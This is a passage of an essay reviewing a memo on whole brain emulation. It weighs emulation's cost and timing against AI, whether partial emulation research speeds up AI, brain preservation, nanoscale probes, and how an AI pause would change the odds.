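Some people want emulation because of AI. They hope emulated people, who would have human values from the start, could do the dangerous research on making AI safe or become the first superhuman minds themselves. Schons says he took up the subject mainly for reasons like these, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less sure of them.

The memo argues that emulations would come too late and cost too much. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors, mostly to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory. At the middle of that range, running one person would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The emulation might think up to five times faster than a living person, which would lower the cost of an hour's thought to as little as $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

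These figures could fall a great deal. Faster chips would help, and so might training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, although the result would then be a simulation rather than an emulation. But faster chips would also make AI cheaper. According to the memo, emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI at ordinary intellectual work, because evolution shaped the brain under constraints that engineers don't have.

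It also questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers would have put far more effort into testing the AI, and a person who woke up as software, able to copy themselves, would be in circumstances no human has ever faced. This part of the argument is weaker, because researchers have much more experience of how people behave than of how advanced AI does, even if little of it covers this situation. But the timing argument doesn't depend on who is more trustworthy. If AGI comes even a year before emulation, people will have to make the early decisions about AGI without any emulations.

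None of this affects people who want emulation for medical research or to survive death. They might be glad if AI came first and did most of the work of developing emulation.

### Whether partial progress mainly helps AI

Research on emulation might make advanced AI arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that finishing a human emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad. Most projects that make progress will stop in that range. They will have produced useful knowledge about how brains compute, and it is easier to build some of the brain's abilities into an AI than to complete a faithful copy of a person.

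Byrnes would prefer emulation without reverse engineering, partly because researchers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write an AI that used them but lacked the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. They could probably do so before anyone had finished an emulation. An emulation built from a scan without such understanding would give AI developers less to use.

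One commenter on the net-harm argument mostly agreed with it but made an exception for some work on connectomes, which they considered among the most worthwhile projects of all. An AI developer can learn much less from a map of a brain's connections than from an explanation of how the cortex learns.

The memo estimates the size of the effect from guesses that neuroscience now contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress and that spending $100 million on emulation would add about 7 per cent to a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, so the spending would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days. The figure for neuroscience is low because, although brains inspired the first artificial neural networks, few of the advances since 2010 owe much to biology.

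An expected acceleration of 0.8 days could also mean a chance of about 1 in 2,400 that the project discovers something that brings AI forward by five years. People who worry about net harm have that case in mind, and the history of ordinary AI advances is little help in estimating how likely it is. A separate calculation in the memo includes a breakthrough of this kind, assuming a 20 per cent chance per decade for all of neuroscience. On that assumption, the same $100 million would bring AI forward by an average of two or three days. This effect is still small, but the memo's estimate of the benefit from the spending is small too.

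### Where preservation and nanoscale probes fit

A company already sells brain preservation, so it comes first in almost any plausible order, but doctors may not accept it as medicine for a long time. McKenzie and colleagues asked when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure based on an indirect measure, such as traceable connections. Eight of their 22 respondents did not know, five said between 2060 and 2100, and only three expected approval before 2040.

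A preserved person doesn't need emulation to arrive before AI, but does need the storage to last until emulation arrives. If the organisation storing a brain has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the brain has about a 68 per cent chance of surviving from 2026 to 2064, Sandberg's median date, and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving until 2125, the neuroscientists' median date. AI would improve these odds if it shortened the wait without causing a catastrophe.

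Nanoscale probes small enough to measure activity inside a neuron would affect whether emulation or AI arrives first. In a 2017 paper, Daniel Eth compared three routes to human-level AI: AI designed from scratch, AI loosely based on the brain, and emulation. Following an argument by Bostrom, he ranked AI loosely based on the brain as the most dangerous, because it would be messier and harder to control than AI designed from scratch and would lack an emulated person's compassion. Eth preferred emulation to come first, because emulated researchers who thought faster than living ones might handle the move to more powerful AI more safely.

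Eth thought that emulation probably requires nanoscale probes, since much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. An AI loosely based on the brain, which is the most dangerous rival to emulation, can ignore most of that detail. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than they help that kind of AI, so he recommended developing them.

The argument has become less relevant since 2017, because today's leading AI is closer to the kind designed from scratch, and probes do nothing to slow it. Probes would also reveal how neurons learn, which is what a designer of brain-like AI would most like to know. They are unlikely to arrive soon. Sandberg and Bostrom expected advanced nanotechnology to speed up emulation considerably, but nobody has built machines that could do it. According to the memo, even a superintelligent AI probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan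 a brain than cutting it up, since any method has to extract petabytes of data from structures about 15 nanometres across. If such probes are possible, AI will probably help to design them, so they would arrive after AI.

### What a pause in AI would change

If governments stopped AI development before AGI, emulation researchers would have more time but less help from AI. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, the pause would have to last more than 15 years for emulation to come first on Schons's optimistic dates, and 32 years on Sandberg's median. Emulation would take longer if the ban also covered the AI tools that trace neurons.

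A pause that began after AGI would be more useful to emulation, because researchers could use the AI that already existed. The memo considers this the only situation in which spending on emulation now might do much to make AI safer. It asks how likely a little extra speed is to matter. Suppose that an emulation takes T months to build after the pause begins, that earlier spending saves Δ months, and that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The saving matters only if the pause collapses in the interval between the earlier and later finishing dates, which has a probability of about

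h × Δ × e^(−hT)

Saving time on the emulation is unlikely to matter if the pause is very stable, because the emulation gets finished anyway, or if it is very unstable, because the emulation is too late anyway. The probability that it matters is highest when h = 1/T, where h is the monthly rate at which the pause is liable to end and T is the number of months needed to finish the emulation. The memo takes T to be 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months, which gives a probability of at most 0.9 per cent. It then multiplies a more typical 0.3 per cent by a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a pause, and by an assumed 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The result is a reduction in that risk of three in a million.

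Every number in this calculation is a guess, and the time saved is the most doubtful. The memo assumes that AI will repeat most of today's research better and faster, so little of it saves time. But AI cannot quickly repeat work that involves long biological waits. If an emulation took 13.8 years after AGI, as in the earlier example, and experiments started now saved one of those years, the highest possible probability would be 2.7 per cent, three times the memo's figure. The most useful preparation for a pause would therefore be slow experiments, such as following how mice learn and remember over several years and then preserving their brains for a later scan.
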